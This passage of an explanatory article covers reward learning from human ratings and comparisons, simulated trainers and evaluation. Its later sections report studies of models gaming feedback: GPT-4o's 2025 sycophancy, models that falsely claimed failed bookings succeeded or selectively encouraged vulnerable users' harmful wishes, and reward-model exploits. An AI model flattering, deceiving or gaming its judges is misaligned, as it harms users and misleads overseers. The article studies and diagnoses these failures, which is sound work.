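More classes allow a more precise answer. With five classes, each judgement can give up to 2.3 bits if the trainer uses the classes equally often. But with more classes, it is harder to remember what separates, for example, a 6 from a 7. A researcher on White and colleagues' team trained the cheetah three times with each number of classes from two to eight. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. If this holds for other people, the twenty participants were using one of the two worst scales tested.

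The results with simulated trainers conflict. For a walking robot, more classes gave better results, and five or six classes beat comparisons. For a four-legged robot, two or three classes beat comparisons, and adding more made the results worse. White and colleagues suspect that the program's evenly spaced boundaries between classes didn't suit that task.

The fitting method may also be responsible. White and colleagues' formula pulls the predicted total for every clip towards the middle of its class, even if one "good" clip is clearly better than another. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, introduced a method called R4 that uses only the order of the classes. It takes one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted total, and compares each clip's rank with its rating:

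$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} (\text{rank}_i - \text{rating}_i)^2$$

If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is $(1 + 0 + 1)/3 \approx 0.67$. R4 uses a smoothed version of the ranks so that small changes to the model can reduce the loss. In simulations, R4's results stayed stable as the number of classes changed, while the older method's results got worse.

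Kharyal and colleagues also asked eight people to rate recorded clips of a robot arm, a hopping robot or both. People could use as many classes as they liked, and add a lower one if they saw something worse than anything before. They ended up using between 4 and 12 classes. The researchers then used R4 and the older method to fit reward models to the same 100 ratings per person and task. On the hopping task, the resulting agents earned an average of 1,410 with R4 and 724 with the older method. R4 also did significantly better on the arm task. Since the ratings were the same, the difference comes from the fitting.

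Nobody in that study made comparisons. Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 against three comparison methods only with simulated trainers, on six robot tasks. R4's agents ended with significantly higher returns on four of the tasks. Each method received the same number of answers, which favours comparisons because a person has to watch two clips to make each one. But R4 also scheduled its questions and selected its clips differently, so its advantage does not come only from ratings.

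### Making comparisons out of live ratings

Pref-GUIDE turns live ratings into comparisons within five-second windows. It reused the ratings from GUIDE's 50 trainers, so it improved on GUIDE without requiring more human time. After their trainers had left, the agents trained for another 15 minutes in *Bowling* and 50 minutes in each maze game.

In the version with voting, the label for each pair of clips is the average of the 50 reward models' votes, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so it preserves disagreement. If the label for clip A is 0.8, the loss is lowest when the model also predicts 0.8, which happens when the two clips' totals differ by $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. A majority vote would change the label to 1, and training would keep pushing the totals apart. Ji and Chen found that averaged votes worked better than majority votes. Fitting one model to everyone's comparisons worked better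 in *Bowling* but not in the maze games, where trainers probably disagreed more.

Voting also made it less important to select good trainers. Agents performed about as well with the votes of all 50 people as with those of the 15 who had done best in the cognitive tests. These 15 made up 30% of the group and supplied 30% to 31% of the winning votes, so the method did not achieve this by giving them more influence.

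This is good evidence that the same human ratings can be more useful as comparisons than as numbers. It isn't evidence that people should make comparisons instead of rating live, because no one in the study compared two clips. Pooling also takes a lot of human time if the ratings don't already exist. Fifty people rating for ten minutes each is over eight hours of work, more than Christiano and colleagues needed for an Atari game. And because each window covers only five seconds of one run, the model gets no direct comparisons between behaviour from early and late in training.

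### Six kinds of feedback, all simulated

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings and comparisons with four other kinds of feedback: demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions. A description scores a group of similar steps instead of one clip. The experiments used six walking, running or swimming robots, one robot arm and three driving simulations.

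A program, rather than people, used the task reward or expert agents to produce 10,000 examples of each kind of feedback. The researchers fitted a reward model to each set and trained new agents with that model, repeating the process with five sets of feedback. A person would need about 12 hours to give 10,000 ratings and about 19 hours to make 10,000 comparisons, at the speeds White and colleagues measured.

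Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the tasks. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally did best, though demonstrations were better for the swimming robot. When the researchers added noise, reward models based on ratings or comparisons became much less accurate, while those based on descriptions lost less accuracy. But descriptions would be hard to collect, since a person would have to recognise what a group of steps has in common.

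These results are evidence against the assumption that comparisons are always the best source of a reward. They can't show whether people make fewer mistakes when comparing than when rating, because the researchers chose how much noise to add to each. Metz and colleagues suggest basing the noise on measurements of real people in future.

The reward model that agreed best with the task reward did not always produce the best agent. Agents did poorly on the four-legged robot task even though the models matched the task reward closely, and they came close to expert performance on the humanoid task with models that matched it less closely. A designer choosing between kinds of feedback should therefore compare the resulting agents as well as the accuracy of the reward models.

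Simulated trainers can also miss things that people notice. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a study in which five volunteers compared clips, with each clip's task reward shown above it to help with close pairs. For some pairs, most volunteers still chose the clip with the lower reward because the other looked clumsy or indirect. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of preference-based methods from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the methods with people other than themselves.

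### Matching the method to the job

Live judgements suit a physical robot, or any agent that can learn a task in minutes while someone watches. TAMER is a reasonable choice if the agent has a small set of actions and the trainer can judge consistently. COACH is better if the trainer tends to praise less as the agent improves, or wants to build a behaviour in stages. If people have already rated an agent live and it must keep learning without them, the designer can convert their ratings into comparisons, as Pref-GUIDE does.

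When a simulator is available and the task takes millions of steps, it makes more sense to collect ratings or comparisons of clips and fit a reward model to them. The evidence conflicts on which of the two is better. Comparisons are often less noisy per answer, but in the only one of these studies where the same people trained agents both ways, ratings were faster and produced agents that were at least as good. That study had only 20 participants and three simple tasks, so it should not decide the choice for tasks where quality is harder to see.

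Ratings are most useful early on, when most behaviour is bad and the designer needs to know whether any of it is acceptable. Later, when nearly every clip deserves the same rating, comparisons can still separate good behaviour from slightly better behaviour. White and colleagues suggest using the two in that order. But similar clips take longest to compare, so later comparisons are slower. Letting people say how strongly they prefer a clip may make each comparison more informative, and Kaufmann and colleagues cite research in which this helped.

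For a new task, a small trial is more reliable than any of these rules. A few trainers can spend half an hour on each method, in random order, and the designer can train an agent from each set of answers. It is better to compare the methods over equal time than over an equal number of answers, unless the designer pays per answer.

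## Checking that the agent does the task and does not merely please its judge

To tell which of two training methods produced the better agent, the designer needs evidence that played no part in the training. The reward the agents trained on can rise while their behaviour gets worse, as it did in the corridor. A trainer's approval can rise in the same way if training has favoured behaviour that only looks good.

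### A test the agent has not trained on

If the task has a natural measure, such as a game score or a number of deliveries, the designer can hide it from the agent and use it only for testing. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the researchers tested simulated robots by freezing each policy every 10,000 training steps, switching off random exploration and averaging the task reward or success rate over ten episodes. The designer must also not use the measure to make training decisions, such as how strong a penalty should be. The ITERS researchers chose their penalty's strength partly by using the correct reward. For a task with no natural measure, such as a backflip, people who took no part in the training can compare videos without knowing which method produced each one.

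An agent may do well in the situations it trained in and fail elsewhere. Testing it with new starting points and moved obstacles, like the blocked path in Knox and Stone's maze, shows whether it has learned more than a fixed route. Retraining with the same reward but a different algorithm shows whether the reward works only with the algorithm it was tuned on.

The people who built the system should not train it, because they know which trainer habits the algorithm was designed for. The same 2024 study surveyed 45 papers on learning from preferences. At most about nine had tested their methods with non-experts, and none of the 45 gave enough information about who the participants were.

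Each method also needs several trainers, since TAMER's best and worst trainers got very different results from the same algorithm. Training ten agents on one person's answers shows how much results vary by chance, but not how much they vary between trainers. It helps if every trainer uses every method, in random order, so that no method benefits from having more skilled trainers. In *CRED* (2026), 25 people each answered six comparisons per task with each of three methods, and the researchers measured how well each learned reward correlated with the true one. They left out a fourth method to avoid tiring the participants.

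Finally, the designer should test the agent after the feedback stops. Running the frozen agent alone shows whether it learned the task or depended on the trainer to steer it. If the agent will keep learning from a reward model, the designer should let it do so in a longer test and record the hidden measure throughout. If that measure falls while the predicted reward rises, the agent is behaving in ways that the model misjudges.

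### Why simulated trainers flatter a method

Researchers often replace the human trainer with a program, because people are slow and expensive. The program usually computes its judgements from the task reward, and the researchers then score the agent with the same reward. Any behaviour that the program judges good therefore also scores well, so the test can't detect an agent that pleases its judge without doing the task. The program also responds immediately, and its judgements don't change with fatigue or rising standards, as a person's can.

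Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, made the program less perfect. Their benchmark had two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, and its simulated trainers compared pairs of clips. Besides a perfect trainer, it included five others, each with one departure from perfection:

- One reversed 10% of its answers.
- One chose at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it was often wrong about similar clips.
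- One gave more weight to the end of a clip. Each step back multiplied the weight by 0.9, so a step 20 steps before the end counted for only 12% as much as the last.
- One refused to answer when both clips were poor.
- One called similar clips equal.

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms and divided each agent's score by that of an agent trained on the true reward. Both algorithms learned fairly efficiently when the trainer's answers were correct, but often did badly when some were wrong. Trainers did little harm by refusing to answer or calling clips equal, and on the four-legged robot those who did so were more useful than the perfect trainer.

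Researchers still test methods in this way. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) reports that its method performed worse when simulated trainers made mistakes or gave too much weight to the start or end of a clip. Such tests can show that a method is fragile, but passing them is weaker evidence that it is robust. Random errors tend to cancel out as answers accumulate. But if every trainer approves of a robot because none of them can see how hard it is pressing, more answers only make the reward model more confident in the mistake.

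### Simulated and real trainers compared

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated two-legged walker with answers from people and from a perfect program. Fifty people compared each pair of clips, and the majority's answer was used. Each agent learned from 1,000 pairs, collected over ten rounds. A score of 1 means the agent did as well as one trained on the task reward.

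| Task | People, after the first round | Program, after the first round | People, after the last round | Program, after the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

At first, when the walker was mostly flailing, people gave more useful answers than the program. Once the walker's behaviour was close to the goal, people found the clips harder to tell apart, and the program did better. Tests with a simulated trainer can therefore overestimate how well an agent trained by people will eventually perform, even if they underestimate its early progress.

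Part of the program's lead comes from the scoring, because its answers were based on the same task reward that measured the result. But the human-trained agents also had real faults. The walker that people had taught to walk was running, with both feet off the ground at once. Its score of 0.80 does not show this, and Metcalf and colleagues noticed it only by looking at the images.

Kharyal and colleagues report only a small gap between agents trained with R4 on human ratings and agents trained with it on simulated ratings. Yet people often gave different ratings to clips with almost the same task reward, which the simulated raters never did.

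A designer choosing between methods mainly needs a simulated trainer to rank them as people would. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, tested this for corrections, where a person takes over from a robot, rather than for good-or-bad judgements. Eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. Simulated trainers often step in when the robot's latest action is poor, but the actions just before people stepped in were hardly worse than the others. People took over when the robot had stopped making progress. The researchers therefore built a simulated trainer that usually steps in when

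$$V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k}) < \delta$$

Here $V^*$ is the value of a state under a good policy, $k$ is how many steps the trainer looks back and $\delta$ is the least progress it will accept. This trainer ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as real people did. A trainer that reacted to single actions and one that stepped in at random matched people's ranking less well. The evidence is limited because the test covered only six algorithms and Teegavarapu and colleagues had tuned $k$ and $\delta$ on human data. But if people's judgements also respond to recent progress, a program that scores each step against an expert will misrepresent them.

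Language models now often simulate the users of chatbots and other software agents. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, rarely showed frustration and gave more positive feedback than people did. As a result, agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

Tests with simulated users can underestimate an agent's success as well as overestimate it. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that on tasks where agents always failed with simulated users, they succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where they succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, they succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Simulators can also detect a problem without identifying what the user wants. *TellOnce* (2026) compared a simulator's corrections with 357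 real ones that five AI researchers had made to coding agents. The simulator's corrections captured the person's actual preference about two-thirds of the time.

### How a thumbs-up trains a language model

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chatbots are probably the largest source of good-or-bad judgements. These judgements cost the company almost nothing, but they don't suit methods that learn from comparisons, because a user normally rates one answer without seeing an alternative.

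Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a method that needs only a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and a label of good or bad. Its full name is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after two psychologists who found that people value outcomes relative to a reference point and are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Like COACH, it changes the policy directly and fits no separate reward model. It starts by measuring how much more likely the answer has become since training began:

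$$r = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the language model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the original. The method then gives each labelled answer a value:

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta (r - z_0)\big) & \text{if the label is good} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta (z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if the label is bad} \end{cases}$$

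The function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is the average of $\lambda - v$, where $\lambda$ depends on the answer's label, so training makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, $z_0 = 0$ and both $\lambda$s are 1. An answer with a thumbs-up starts at $r = 0$, with a value of 0.5 and a loss of 0.5. When $r$ reaches 10, the value is 0.73 and the loss is 0.27. At $r = 50$, the value is 0.993, and the loss pushes the answer's probability up only about 1/38 as strongly as at the start. For an answer of 200 tokens (words or parts of words), $r = 50$ means that each token has become about 28% more likely on average. KTO therefore has little further effect on answers the model has already learned.

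The push is equally weak at $r = -50$, when an answer is labelled "good" but training has made it much less likely. This protects the model from some wrong labels, since a thumbs-up that contradicts everything else has little effect. But a correct label that teaches something unusual may also have little effect.

The reference point $z_0$ measures how far the model as a whole has moved from the original. If training makes a good answer more likely only through a crude change that also shifts the model's other answers, $z_0$ rises too and cancels the gain. Calculating $z_0$ exactly would take too long, so the algorithm estimates it by pairing each prompt in a small batch with the answer to another prompt.

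The two weights, $\lambda_D$ for good answers and $\lambda_U$ for bad ones, correct for unequal numbers of labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping $\lambda_D n_D / (\lambda_U n_U)$ between 1 and 1.5, where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of good and bad answers. With one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-down, each good answer should count 10 to 15 times as much as a bad one. For a task such as avoiding abusive language, where preventing bad answers matters more, they suggest a ratio below 1.

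Across models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO (direct preference optimization), a widely used method that learns from pairs of answers. On one test of school mathematics problems, KTO scored 53.5% and DPO 40.0%. But the researchers made most of the labels by splitting up comparisons, marking the preferred answer good and the other bad. KTO still did well when they kept only one answer per prompt, so it doesn't need the pairs. These tests don't show what happens when the labels come from users who press a button because an answer pleased them.

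### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the other rewards used in training. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably increased the shift towards flattery because they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI calls this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent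 data, and OpenAI reports no experiment that removed only the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

The tests before the release missed the problem. None of the required tests measured flattery, and the results of automatic evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good. In such trials OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so the trial relied partly on the same kind of judgement as the training. An answer that flatters a user into pressing thumbs-up does well in both. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users seemed to like it, and later said this was the wrong decision.

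OpenAI promised to test for flattery, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to hold back a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Models that learned whom to manipulate

Several months before that update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had studied what such ratings could teach a model. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, by repeated rounds of KTO. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, collected their ratings and learned from the best and worst conversations. Language models played the users and gave all the ratings. There were four kinds of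 conversation:

- **Therapy.** A user wanted support for a harmful wish, such as returning to drug use. The model learned to encourage it.
- **Booking.** The model's booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see this. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- **Advice.** A user was unsure whether to try something harmful. The model learned to leave out the risks, because users who went ahead gave better ratings afterwards.
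- **Politics.** The model learned to agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme.

In the first experiments, every therapy user rewarded encouragement. Williams and colleagues then made most of them reward good advice instead. Even when only 2% still rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from clues in their descriptions and gave harmful answers mainly to them.

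Training favours this because it raises the average rating. Suppose these 2% give +1 to a harmful answer and −1 to a good one, and everyone else does the opposite. A model that always answers well averages 0.96, and one that always answers harmfully averages −0.96. A model that gives each group the answers it prefers averages 1. Someone watching the average would see a slight improvement of 0.04 over the model that always answers well.

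Standard tests missed most of the harm. Scores for flattery and abusive language often barely changed, and they didn't change at all when 2% of users were open to manipulation. Adding ordinary safety examples during training improved some of these scores but didn't reduce the harmful behaviour much, even when the examples made up 75% of the data.

The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

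These experiments show what training does if such users exist, but they don't measure how common such users are. Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users' instructions themselves and admit that the advice setting was unrealistic. They ran no tests with real people, partly because exposing people to such answers would have been unethical, but they cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught language models to convince people of wrong answers. The GPT-4o case adds evidence from real users, although it concerns flattery and not the targeting of a few vulnerable users.

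### Penalties that change during training

In recent work, language models do more of the judging. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), a language model trained to imitate users talked to assistants and also rated them. Assistants trained on these ratings did slightly better than those trained with a separate, larger judge, and their training took less than half the compute. But if a simulator is as easy to please as those in the comparison with 451 people, an assistant may learn to satisfy the simulator rather than real users.

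In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) revised the reward while a language model was training, without ratings from live users. One task was to reply to patients as a counsellor, with a reward model based on clinical psychologists' judgements. The other was to write short stories, with a reward model fitted to people's preferences between stories.

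With the reward model alone, the predicted reward kept rising while scores on a separate benchmark rose and then fell. Eventually, about 60% of the counsellor's replies started with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt.

The researchers' method, Dynalize, looks for such habits during training:

1. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent answers with their scores.
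2. If the reward model seems to favour an undesirable habit, GLM 5.2 writes a penalty for it.
3. A smaller language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, checks every new answer against the current penalties.
4. The system drops a penalty once no answer in a sample triggers it.

The reward becomes

$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of current penalties that } y \text{ triggers})$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score.

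| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, late in training | Stories, best | Stories, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With changing penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and scored the counselling benchmark, so the trained model might only have learned GLM 5.2's preferences. The result was similar when Kimi K3, a different language model, scored the benchmark (4.05 against 3.59 late in training). That makes this explanation less likely, but the scores don't measure whether patients would be better off.

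Correcting the reward model didn't solve the problem. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000 or so, each pairing a good reply with one that showed a known bad habit. A new counsellor trained on the corrected model learned to exploit it through mostly different habits, and its benchmark score again rose and fell. The old and new reward models agreed with held-out human preferences almost equally often (78.5% and 78.6%), so this common check did not reveal the problem. Dynalize is limited too, because it can penalise a habit only after the habit has appeared in the model's answers.

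### Does training on approval select for seeming good?

Training strengthens whatever behaviour a judge approves of, and a judge can approve only of what they notice and believe. An agent can therefore win approval either by doing good work or by appearing to. When the appearance is easier to produce, training tends to favour it, and longer training strengthens this effect. Baldo's counsellors and Williams's booking assistants both illustrate the problem.

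High scores can overstate an answer's quality even if nothing tries to mislead the judge. Suppose a judge's score is an answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Answers that score 2 points above average are then, on average, only 1 point better than the average answer, and the other point is error. If the spread of the errors is half as large, answers with the same score are 1.6 points better. Training can widen the gap between score and quality, because the model can learn to cause errors, for instance by hiding a failed booking.

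One remedy is to give judges better information. If the booking user could see the tool's error message, they would give the lie a thumbs-down. Judges also need to know what the agent can do. Someone who thinks a robot can cross a narrow ledge may prefer a clip in which it heads for the ledge, even if this robot would fall. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed their preferences, and simple interventions changed those beliefs. But better information won't help when judges want the wrong thing, as with the therapy users, who could read every word of the answers they rewarded.

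Judges can also wait until they see the consequences. A traveller who rates the conversation at the airport will know whether the ticket exists. *RLHS* (2025) avoids the wait by simulating what happens next before asking for a judgement. Its researchers used a language model in place of shoppers, and in ten scenarios it preferred the same shop, out of two, as most of the 30 people they asked. Ten scenarios is a small sample, and comparing the model with the majority leaves out the minority that a manipulative model would target. Waiting for real consequences is also difficult, because many users never come back to give a rating and the algorithm has to work out which of many answers led to the outcome.

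The designer can also combine approval with other evidence. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring not only approval but also whether people delegate, check and step in when they should, since someone who has stopped checking an unreliable assistant may still be very happy with it. Adding signals helps only if they have enough weight and cover different faults, as the weakened main reward in GPT-4o and the booking filter showed. The designer should keep at least one signal out of training, because the model can learn to satisfy any signal it trains on.

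### Symptoms, causes and tests

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward rises but the hidden task measure doesn't | The reward model has errors, or the agent has found a positive circuit | Watch the highest-scoring episodes and compare their reward with that of a good run |
| Ratings rise but careful testers are uneasy | The agent is pleasing its judges | Show new judges the full record, or ask the same judges again after the outcome |
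| Average ratings are good but a few users get harmful answers | The agent treats users differently | Repeat the same request with different user descriptions, and read the top-rated conversations |
| One phrase or movement appears everywhere | The reward model favours it | Count how often it occurs in earlier and later versions |
| The method works with a simulated trainer but not with people | The program's timing, mistakes or standards are unrealistic | Have several people who didn't build the system train agents with each method |
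| Performance falls after the trainer leaves | The trainer was steering the agent, or the reward model is out of date | Run the frozen agent alone, and compare new judgements with the model's predictions |
| The agent succeeds only in familiar situations | It has learned a route, or the reward suits only one training setup | Change the starting points and obstacles, then retrain with another algorithm |
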